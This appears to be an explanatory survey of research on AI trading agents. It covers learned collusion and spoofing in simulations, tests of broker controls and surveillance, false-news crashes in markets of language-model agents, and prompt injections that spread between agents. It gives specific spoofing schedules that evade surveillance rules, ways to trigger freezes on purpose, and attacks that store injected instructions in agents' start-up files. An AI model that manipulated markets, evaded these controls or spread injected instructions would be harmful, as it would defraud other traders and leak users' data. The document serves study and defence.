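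Dou gives two reasons why this strategy is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. First, once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. For example, suppose two speculators each hold 100 shares at $104 and the trend followers have stopped buying. If they sell together, they get an average of $103 a share. If one sells first, that one gets $103.50 a share and the other gets $102.50. Second, if one speculator sells early and keeps the price from rising much, the others have little way to punish that speculator. The planning programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate version of the price triggers described above, again without communicating. They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong.

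Dou writes that the programs "significantly amplify market fragility", but neither this summary nor Goldstein's talk quantifies the effect. Georgia State University described the paper as a preliminary draft when Dou presented it there. The result is good evidence that planning programs can discover such a scheme, but it doesn't show how far they would move a real price.

The Bank of England has raised a related concern, that trading models may learn to profit from market stress. A program can be rewarded for profiting from a fall that ruins other traders, just as it is for any other profit, and if it can anticipate the effects of its own trades, it might learn to cause such a fall.

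### Why volatility may not reveal the problem

Aldridge reaches a similar conclusion about trend followers by mathematics instead of training. In the simplest version of the model, each period's price change is

change = *β* × (direction of the last change) + news,

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If trend followers dominate, *β* is positive. If traders who bet against the last move dominate, it is negative.

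Suppose the news follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals *β*. In the trend followers' market, a fall is followed by another 84% of the time, so a run of falls lasts 1 / (1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 periods, on average. In the other market, the chance is 16% and the average run lasts about 1.2 periods. A change of any given size is equally common in both markets, so volatility, trading volume and the frequency of large losses are identical. A regulator who watched only these measures could not tell the two markets apart.

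The remedy is to count how often successive changes go in the same direction. With feedback as strong as in this example, 27 observations are enough to identify the market correctly 95% of the time. If the feedback is a tenth as strong, Aldridge's test may need up to 2,700 observations, and no test could reach the same accuracy with fewer than about 80. At one observation a minute, 2,700 observations take about seven trading days, which is quick enough for a supervisor reviewing a market but too slow for a circuit breaker, which has to act within minutes.

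In Aldridge's model, profit-seeking agents that can choose their strategy join the trend followers, and those that bet against the trend lose money. Participation tends towards all or nothing, because each agent that joins makes the trend last longer, which makes following it more profitable. But the price in this model has no underlying value to return to, which removes the usual reason for betting against a trend. That reason remains in Dou's model and bubbles still form, so Dou's model is the stronger evidence. Market makers can steady the price in Aldridge's model, but past a certain point they all leave at once.

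### TradeGauntlet's test of controls

Nandi and colleagues built TradeGauntlet, a simulated order book, to test both trading agents and the controls that a broker might place around them. They first gave two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, honest tasks such as buying a fixed quantity cheaply or acting as a market maker. In 1,680 sessions, neither model set off a spoofing alert. The only alerts came when a model accidentally traded with itself. Without controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, but in only 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

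The weaker of the two sets of controls checked each order separately. It rejected orders larger than twice the quantity normally on offer at the best price, orders at a third price level on the same side, and orders that would trade with the account's own. The stronger set also capped the total size of the account's waiting orders on each side. Together they stopped Sonnet from trading with itself, but reduced the volume it both bought and sold by about 15%. Most of the rejected orders broke the limit on price levels, which market makers often have a good reason to exceed.

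Next, a search program looked for ways to profit from fake orders. It could vary the number, size, distance and timing of the orders, and it lost points whenever it set off an alert. Unlike Byrd's profit-seeking trader, its objective explicitly included manipulation. One schedule it found places 40 lots (units of quantity) one price step from the best price, cancels them, and then places another 40 five steps away before trading on the other side. The surveillance rules for large orders covered only orders within three steps of the best price, so they missed it. The schedule's gain was 81% of that from a cruder one that had set off an alert every time.

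The table shows the gain per session from the price's reaction to the fake orders, measured in price steps times lots. The first column of figures is based on an assumed strong reaction, and the second on the reaction that Nandi and colleagues estimated for Microsoft shares.

| Control | Strong reaction | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Check on each order | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Total capped at twice the normal quantity | 6.1 | 2.7 |
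| Total capped at the normal quantity | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The check on each order did little because a spoofer can split a large order into small ones. Without controls, a longer search found a schedule worth 5.0 for Microsoft, which suggests that the looser cap removes roughly 40% of the best available gain. But the cap removes at most a quarter if only orders near the best price affect other traders. The schedules also lost money overall in nearly every test because of the spread on their real trades. Fake orders reduced the loss, which would still help someone who had to trade anyway.

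These caps affected honest traders to very different degrees. The looser one did not affect a small market maker or two programs buying gradually, but a patient market maker, which left large orders waiting, lost 31% of its volume, though no detectable profit. The stricter cap nearly shut out both of the larger market makers, and one of the gradual buyers completed 20 percentage points less of its order. A separate limit on frequent cancellations reduced the large market maker's volume by 9%.

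Surveillance after the event involved a similar trade-off.

| Detector | Manipulative sessions caught (of 2,400) | False alarms on the large market maker (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 1,816 | 22 |
| Trained detector | 2,400 | 15 |

The trained detector's perfect score is less impressive because it had learned from schedules of the same general type as those it was tested on. These schedules all ended with an order that traded immediately, while the honest programs mostly waited for others to trade with them. The detector might miss a manipulator that also waited.

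Nandi and colleagues also point out that a control can make an alert impossible. If a cap blocks orders above twice the normal quantity and an alert requires three times that quantity, there will be no alerts whatever the agent attempts. A firm that reports no alerts may have a well-behaved agent or one whose attempts were all blocked. The firm's log of rejected orders would help distinguish between the two.

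### Would the tricks work in a real market?

Goldstein argues that these simulations carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, while the programs "do not know the difference". Slides from the ECB on the same research more cautiously describe such experiments as "less subject" to this worry.

The argument addresses only the program, which may behave the same way in a simulation and in a real market. The other traders may behave differently. Simulated trend followers keep buying after every rise because the researchers wrote that rule. Real ones may run out of money or notice that they keep losing, as Timber Hill did before it changed its program.

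*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) compared simulated AI traders with an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked. When many AI traders interacted, they did much worse than the ideal trader, because each one's random experiments disturbed the prices the others were learning from. A scheme that a few speculators discover in a simulation with little noise may therefore be much harder to learn when many are learning at once.

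TradeGauntlet allows a more direct check. Nandi and colleagues ran schedules that the search had found on calm, artificial prices against real Microsoft price movements from one day in 2012. With a strong price reaction, the gain was almost unchanged, but the schedule set off alerts in 16 of 30 periods, compared with none on the artificial prices. Searching again on the real movements reduced the alerts to 4 but also cut the gain by about 70%. The manipulation therefore carried over to the real price movements better than the method of hiding it did. The other traders' reactions were still simulated.

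Language models complicate Goldstein's argument further, because their behavior depends on the wording of the task. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to take over the search for evasive schedules, it refused in all 240 rounds. The same model might behave differently if an owner asked only for profit and it arrived at manipulation while pursuing that goal.

Goldstein's claim is most convincing when the target is a single program with a fixed rule. A good copy of Timber Hill's program would have reacted in a simulator just as the original did in Oslo, and a learning agent could have trained against the copy for free.

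### Rules that look for intent

The American ban on spoofing requires proof of intent to cancel orders, but an agent that has learned to spoof may leave none of the evidence that helped convict Coscia. Its owner told it to make a profit, and its table contains only estimates of what each action will earn.

The planning programs in Dou's simulations pose a further problem because their scheme does not depend on fake orders. They buy and later sell, as Larsen and Veiby did, so the American definition of spoofing would not cover them even if someone could prove their intent. Collusion would be no easier to prove, because Goldstein notes that regulators have looked for explicit communication or intent, assuming that people could hardly collude for long without either. Programs in the simulations did so, and Goldstein concludes that the rules may have to change.

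A ban based mainly on effects, like Norway's, would cover a learning agent but could also penalize honest traders. In TradeGauntlet, when the price reaction was the one estimated for Microsoft, the patient market maker gained more from the price's reaction to its waiting orders than any schedule from the main search did. Its orders were genuine, so a rule against profiting from such reactions would have punished an honest trader.

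Holding the owner responsible for testing and supervising the agent may be more practical. Rules requiring brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange already apply regardless of the trader's intent. An owner who keeps an agent running after repeated warnings about its trades would also find it harder to plead ignorance. That does not cover a first offence, though, and supervision does little about collusion between two firms' agents, since each firm may see nothing unusual in its own agent's cautious trading.

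## False news and markets of language-model agents

Someone who plants false news can make many traders sell at once without placing fake orders. Hoaxes in 2000 and 2013 set off such selling in American shares, though nobody has established how much of it came from programs. In experiments published in 2026, language models often sold their whole holding after a false headline, and a few hundred agents that traded this way could crash a simulated market. Automatically freezing the agents' orders prevented most of the fall. The pause that American exchanges apply to individual stocks never started after the headline.

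### The Emulex press release of August 2000

Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had bet against Emulex, which made components that connect computers to storage devices. According to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), he sold 3,000 borrowed shares at about $80 each. A week later the price had passed $113, and he was down more than $97,000.

On the evening of 24 August, Jakob emailed Internet Wire, a press-release service where he had recently worked, and pretended to act for Emulex. He told it to publish a release falsely announcing that the chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate a profit as a loss, and that the SEC was investigating its accounts.

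| Time on 25 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. | Internet Wire publishes the release |
| 10:13 | A news service runs a headline based on it |
| 10:13–10:29 | 2.3 million shares trade, and the price falls from $103.94 to $43 |
| 10:29 | Nasdaq halts trading after Emulex tells it the release is false |
| Later that day | Trading resumes, and the shares close at $105.75 |

Jakob bought back the borrowed shares just before the halt and made over $54,000. He also bought 3,500 shares while they were cheap and sold them three days later, after the price had recovered, for a profit of more than $186,000. Other investors lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16857* (2001). A judge sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison.

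Nasdaq's halt worked well because Emulex could refute the story before trading resumed, but it did not help investors who had already sold as the price fell. The SEC did not mention trading programs in its releases on the case, and people acting on a headline could have caused the whole fall.

### The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted on the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Press Herald reported that the Dow Jones index lost 143 points, or about 1%, in two minutes. The Associated Press (2013) published a denial at 1:12 p.m., four or five minutes after the tweet, and share prices quickly recovered.

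News reports often put the damage at $136.5 billion. Reuters calculated this figure by applying the 0.93% fall to the total value of the S&P 500, so it was a paper loss, and it lasted minutes.

Many people blamed programs that read the news. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which programs that scan news feeds treated the false AP tweet as true. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) noted that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold their articles in a form trading programs could read. But the message never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. So a program would have needed to read Twitter or react to prices that were already falling.

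Programs may also have deepened the fall without reading any news. In *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, Baldauf and Mollner (2016) studied trading on the Toronto exchange around the time of the tweet. They found that fast traders gained by cancelling outdated offers, which thins the order book, and by posting new ones first.

The University at Buffalo (2015) wrote that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* adds that claims about the programs' role are difficult to test because the programs are secret. Wang and Saxena nevertheless attribute the fall to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

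### How three language models answered false news

Wang and Saxena tested how three language models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash (below, Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini), react to a false headline while managing a position of 300 shares. Each request gave recent prices and the profit or loss on the position. Half of the requests also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer with an order to buy, sell or hold.

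Without the report, the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

Luna sold in 77% of cases with the report, and the other two sold in every case. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline was instead about a resignation or a lower profit forecast.

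Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False news | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation, invented for the test | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | almost never | 99% | 90% |
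| Tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 answers about the two supposed explosions, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it always sold in response to the Emulex press release, perhaps because a press release appears to come from the company itself. Selling is also reasonable if such news is true. The models could not look anything up, so the test does not show whether they would check a report if they could.

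Wang and Saxena used the AP tweet to test whether a model was judging the news or remembering it. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of its answers. Most of the other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, Gemini sold in 96% of its answers. Its apparent caution came mostly from recognizing a famous text, which would not help against a new hoax. A test that uses only well-known hoaxes will therefore make a model look safer than it is.

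### From one agent to four hundred

One investor who sells 300 shares by mistake hardly matters to anyone else. To find out when such sales add up to a crash, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Every second, the price changes by

*λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise.

The price impact *λ* starts at $0.0004 a share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. The impact can rise fivefold when prices become volatile. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

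The price therefore stops falling once the value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells. If others sell *S* shares a second, that happens at about *S* / 80 dollars below $100. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%.

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds. Wang and Saxena had measured a delay this long in TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model agents discuss each trade. The simulated agents buy or sell as often as the real models did in the same situation. The fake report of an SEC investigation reaches 14 out of 15 agents.

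With 400 agents, about 373 receive the report. If they all sell within 240 seconds, they sell 467 shares a second, which lowers the price by about $5.80. The price briefly falls further because the orders arrive in lumps of 300 shares while *λ* is rising. The deepest fall averaged 9.6%.

Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. These results are for DeepSeek agents, and those for the other two models were within eight percentage points of them.

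| Agents | Runs with a flash crash after the fake headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |
| 400 | 100% |

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes, fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. On average, the agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. Someone who had sold borrowed shares beforehand, as Jakob did, could have profited without breaking into any agent.

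A shared headline can crash the market without a cascade. Luna agents ignore price changes, so one agent's sale does not cause another's, but they crashed the market almost as often as the other agents did. In the formula *d* / (1 − *g*), the headline makes the first fall, *d*, large, so the market can crash even if the loop gain, *g*, is zero.

DeepSeek agents can also amplify a fall they did not start. When the program above sold its 120,000 shares, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 2.6% to 6.7%. They deepened a 9.2% crash, about as large as that of May 2010, to 17.3%. Gemini agents amplified both falls less, and Luna agents did not amplify either.

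The results for price falls are less certain than those for the headline, because the agents' behaviour in each situation comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the selling program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100%. They also checked the headline result by having Luna make every agent's decision live, using prices that the agents had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as before.

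### Four controls and a stop-loss

Wang and Saxena tested three controls outside the model, as well as Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule that pauses a share if its price stays at the edge of a moving band.

- The automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within one minute.
- The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
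- The second-source check ignores a headline until another source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Selling program | Large outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
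| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze works against all three shocks because it reacts to the price, whatever the cause. The hard limits act later, since an agent can sell on the headline before it has lost anything, and the market still crashed in 6% of headline runs.

The second-source check succeeds partly because the simulation assumes that no other source repeats the fake headline. In 2000, several news organisations republished the Emulex release, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), so a program that merely counted sources would have accepted it. Users retweeted the 2013 AP tweet 4,000 times in under five minutes, so counting retweets would not have caught it, though checking AP's own wire would have. When the second-source check failed for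 half of the 400 simulated agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

Slow agents could also check the news again just before sending an order. AP denied the tweet after about as much time as one of these agents takes to decide, so a second check might have found the denial. It would not have helped with Emulex, where the false release went uncorrected for almost an hour.

A stop-loss order was much worse than no control. When each agent automatically sold its position after a 3% loss, instead of just ceasing to trade, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of sales triggered another, whereas an agent that stops trading without selling adds nothing to the next round. If all 400 agents sold at once, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 even at the calm value of *λ*.

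The freeze did not help here because the simulated stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss orders in place, the large outside crash turned into a collapse in every run. A firm that installs a freeze therefore has to decide whether it also covers automatic sales meant to protect the customer.

### Why the moving price band missed the fall

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average used to set the 5% band fell along with the price, as it would in a steady fall of $2 a minute.

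| Minutes after selling starts | Price | Five-minute average | Lower edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $98 | $99.80 | $94.81 |
| 2 | $96 | $99.20 | $94.24 |
| 3 | $94 | $98.20 | $93.29 |
| 4 | $92 | $96.80 | $91.96 |

The price falls 8% and ends four cents above the edge. If it had fallen 8% in one minute, it would have dropped well below the edge, which would still have been at about $94.

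The margin is so small that some of these falls might have triggered the real rule, because its reference price lags slightly behind a plain average. But they would have been less likely to breach the wider band that applies to most smaller companies, which may be the closer comparison because the simulated share is thinly traded.

Some hoaxes would trigger the rule. Emulex's share price fell by more than 5% a minute on average. At that pace, a price is about 13% below its five-minute average, which would have breached either band if the rule had existed in 2000. The simulated crashes don't trigger the rule because slow agents spread their sales over several minutes, but a real hoax would also reach faster traders.

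### False halts and how to cause one

The freeze has to be sensitive enough to act before most of the orders arrive. Its threshold is three times the typical one-minute price movement in a calm market. With noise of one cent a second, that is at most about 23 cents. A single agent's sale moves the price by 12 cents, so two or three sales in the same minute can cause a false halt.

In a calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents, the freeze stopped them 0.6 times on average, which would be about four false halts in a normal trading day of six and a half hours. Gemini agents trade more, and the freeze stopped them 2.4 times an hour, leaving them unable to trade for about 24 minutes of each hour. Raising the threshold from three to five times the typical movement reduced the false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the hard limits, this looser freeze still kept the fall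 within 1.5 percentage points of what it was without agents.

An attacker could also trigger the freeze on purpose. In this market, selling about 600 shares at once would be enough, at a cost of roughly $70 in price impact. Repeating the sale every ten minutes could keep all the agents out of the market. That would do little harm to investors who only want to hold their shares, but someone could use it to remove competing buyers. Wang and Saxena did not test this.

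Wang and Saxena also tested whether a freeze harms investors by keeping them from selling when bad news is true. They lowered the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners lost 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points more than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. Stopping the agents cost their owners nothing because the agents decide too slowly to sell before the price drops, though a faster agent might have sold in time.

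### Deeper markets, different clocks and smaller orders

Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. With twice as many value traders, 200 DeepSeek agents never crashed the market after the headline, but 400 always did. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026. All of them would have to hold the same share and respond to the same headline in the same way, which is a strong assumption because customers can choose among thousands of shares.

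The timing of the agents' decisions also affects the market. In the main experiment, the agents act at different moments but all have a 240-second decision cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, their sales spread out, and 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the rate was back up to 97%. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, they deepened the large outside crash to 35.9%, because the shorter cycle led them to sell into the fall sooner.

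Splitting orders helped in the same way. With 200 agents, selling in two equal parts reduced the crash rate from about 90% to about 15%, and selling in four parts reduced it to zero. But with 400 or more agents, the headline crashed the market in every run even when the agents split their orders.

Crashes are probably too easy in the experiment because every agent holds the same share and sells its whole position, and none can check the news. The value traders probably make crashes harder than they would be in a real market, since they know the true value and keep buying however far the price falls, whereas real buyers hesitated on 6 May 2010. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about which controls work, and why, than about how many agents it would take to crash a real share.

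### Do shared models cause the danger?

Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so Wang and Saxena tested a mix, with agents divided equally among the three models. After the headline, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs, because all three models usually sell in response to it. In the large outside crash, the mix reduced the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna does not sell when prices drop.

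Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar language models' trading decisions are. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain. The remaining parts were more similar between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company did not significantly affect the similarity.

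Similar errors do not cancel out when many agents trade. If each agent's error has variance *σ*², and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors, the variance of the average error of *N* agents is

(1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*².

The second term does not shrink as agents join. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for one model and a second term of 0.010. The average error of ten agents therefore has a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the agents were independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports that ten agents running on one model forecast only about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters.

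Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market. When the models had good information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's value. In another test, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When the models did all the trading, the price was five to seven times further from the share's value than in a market of random traders. However, the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they follow instructions.

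### Kohli's test of staggered selling

Kohli reached a different conclusion about shared models. In a simulation with 20 shares, AI agents manage the savings of many clients, using real price movements from 1990 to 2022. The language model supplies views on which shares to prefer. Separate automatic rules cut a client's holdings when prices become volatile or the client has lost 15%.

Kohli measured how far the agents pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. At the start, the agents manage 5% of the market, and one model provider serves about 80% of clients.

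| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice for each client | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk settings for each client | −52% |
| Participation breaker | −35% |
| Spread trades, varied settings and the breaker together | −63% |

Once the agents' combined trading passes 20% of a normal day's volume, the participation breaker limits it to 10%. On its own, the breaker tripped on about 15% of days. With the other two measures in place, it tripped on fewer than 1%, and Kohli found no measurable cost to clients.

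Provider diversity made no difference because the models' views mostly move money from one share to another. If a million agents decide that Microsoft is a better investment than Exxon, they push Microsoft's price up and Exxon's down, and the market as a whole barely moves. When volatility rises, the automatic rules sell both shares, whichever model the client uses.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a rule that reacts to volatility, varying the settings reduced the fall by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by 19%. For rules that react to a client's losses, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference.

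### Where the two accounts conflict

Kohli's result contradicts *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), which argues that the danger comes from similar models, not from the size of the automated sector. In Kohli's simulation, the agents' effect on the market grows with their share of it. Doubling that share makes the worst falls almost 40% larger, while a greater concentration of model providers does not make them larger.

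The conflict with Ross and colleagues is narrower, since they also doubt that more providers would help. They blame the models' similar reasoning, whereas Kohli blames automatic selling rules. Each study's design favours its answer. Ross and colleagues simulate a single stock, so when the models are all pessimistic, they all sell it and have nothing else to buy. Kohli's agents can make only small adjustments based on their views, so in ordinary trading no model can make all its clients sell everything.

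Wang and Saxena's mixed market suggests how both could be right. In that market, the language model decides whether to sell after the price falls, so changing the model changes the selling rule. In Kohli's market, the selling rule is separate and stays the same when the client switches models. A wider mix of models should therefore help only if the models sell under different conditions. Both simulations suggest that spreading sales over time helps, although enough additional agents could still crash Wang and Saxena's market.

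Kohli also tested false information. When it reached every agent for five days, the market fell by about 1.2% with one dominant provider and 1.3% with ten equal ones, so provider diversity again did not help. When it reached only one provider's clients, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%. Having many providers therefore protects against an attack on one of them, but not against a false headline that reaches every agent. Staggered trading, varied settings and the breaker together roughly halved the damage when every provider was affected.

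Using several different models may not be enough to produce a diverse mix of orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, the Mistral-based agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across all the runs, the agents went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

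Someone writing a false announcement could therefore choose wording that attracts the agents most likely to trade the desired way. They would need to test the wording, because in later experiments the same change did not always favour the same model. Li and Bandyopadhyay also used small models in a market where prices could hardly move, so their results show which agents trade but not how far a price would fall.

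## Harmful instructions that spread between AI agents

A false headline can mislead many trading agents at once because they all read the same news. A planted instruction can also spread from one agent to the next through the emails, files and messages that agents write. In experiments published in 2026, such instructions reached most of the agents in several simulated groups, though a short warning could prevent nearly all of the spread. No large outbreak seems to have been confirmed outside the laboratory.

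### How one agent infects another

A language model receives both its user's request and any documents it consults as text, and it cannot always tell which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting text that the model will read and treat as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the basic case, in which a user asks an AI for help with a task and the AI visits a web page where an attacker has planted such text.

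The attack spreads if the agent copies the instruction into something that another agent will read. Suppose Anna's assistant reads a report with a planted instruction and saves the instruction to its memory. A week later, Anna asks for a summary to send to Ben. The assistant includes the instruction in the summary, and Ben's assistant reads it. An agent is infected once it has stored the instruction and is likely to pass it on. Some agents keep their standing instructions in a file that they load at every start. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that stores its instruction in such a file, where it remains after the conversation ends.

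### The first experiments

Wang and Saxena summarise the early demonstrations. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi attacked email assistants that look up old messages before they write new ones. Each assistant that processed the attacker's email leaked data and forwarded the email's instruction. The researchers called their attack Morris II, after a 1988 program that spread across the early internet within hours.

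Gu and co-authors (2024) simulated up to one million image-reading agents that chatted in pairs. They put an image manipulated to make agents ignore their safety training into one agent's memory, and the image spread exponentially to almost all the others. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that an instruction can also copy itself from agent to agent within one team.

Triedman and co-authors (2025) found that malicious web content led teams of agents built on GPT-4o to run an attacker's code in 58 to 90% of trials, even when none of the agents was vulnerable to prompt injection on its own. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss this risk.

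### When an outbreak grows

Wang and Saxena use a branching model, in which each infected agent can infect several others, to estimate whether one agent can start an outbreak:

*R* = *k* × *p*.

Here *k* is the number of agents that read what an infected agent writes, and *p* is the chance that each reader becomes infected and passes the instruction on. *R* is the expected number of new infections per infected agent, and an outbreak can keep growing only if *R* is above 1.

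With ten readers, the results for a *p* of 5% and 15% are:

| Chance per reader | *R* | Infected after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Chance of a lasting outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 20.8 | 171 | 63% |

The numbers of infected agents are averages and include the first one. They add up like the falls in a market cascade, so when *R* is below 1, the average total is 1 / (1 − *R*), with *R* in place of the loop gain. Chance matters more than in a market cascade, though. An outbreak with an *R* of 1.5 still has a 37% chance of dying out, because the first few infected agents may infect nobody.

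A market cascade can also happen without any infected agents, because each program sells in response to a price that really has fallen. Wang and Saxena point out that finding and isolating compromised agents therefore cannot stop the cascade.

Wang and Saxena used published success rates for prompt injection as their values of *p*. In one test, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, so ten readers would bring *R* to 1.07. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.6%, four readers would be enough to bring *R* above 1. They conclude that making models more resistant cannot by itself make a widely read channel safe. But these rates include agents that follow an instruction without passing it on, so they are upper limits for *p*. If only half of the misled agents passed the instruction on, ten Opus readers would give an *R* of about 0.5.

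### Tests on more recent models

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an attack on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The researchers sent one message to one agent, and all six agents in the test group disclosed private data and forwarded the message. Each forwarded it to one other agent, so *R* was about 1 and the message circulated for over twelve minutes without multiplying. It stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for.

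Microsoft contrasts GPT-5's trouble in this network with an earlier marketplace test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. Both the model and the setting changed, so the comparison does not show that networks make models more vulnerable.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one planted infected file. The assistants interacted only by reading and writing files that their users exchanged. The paper also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files.

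| Model | Infected, small groups | Infected, groups of 30 | Chance of infection from reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 100% |

The figures for small groups count every assistant that stored the attacker's goal, including some that lost the instruction to spread it. In the large groups, each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, *R*, then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out.

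Individual assistants and files varied widely around these averages. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. In one run, a single file caused 22 of 30 infections, directly or through later files, and kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps.

The attack was expensive to develop for the stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna and gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version relied on an outside service run by the attacker, so it would fail if the assistants could contact only approved sites.

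Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They first placed one infected agent in a team of six writing software. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more easily.

They also tested chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an infected agent talked briefly with a new one, and both then lost everything except their files. Agents that had stored the instruction in their start-up file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had stored it elsewhere. At those rates, *R* would exceed 1 if each infected agent contacted at least two new agents in the first case, or six in the second.

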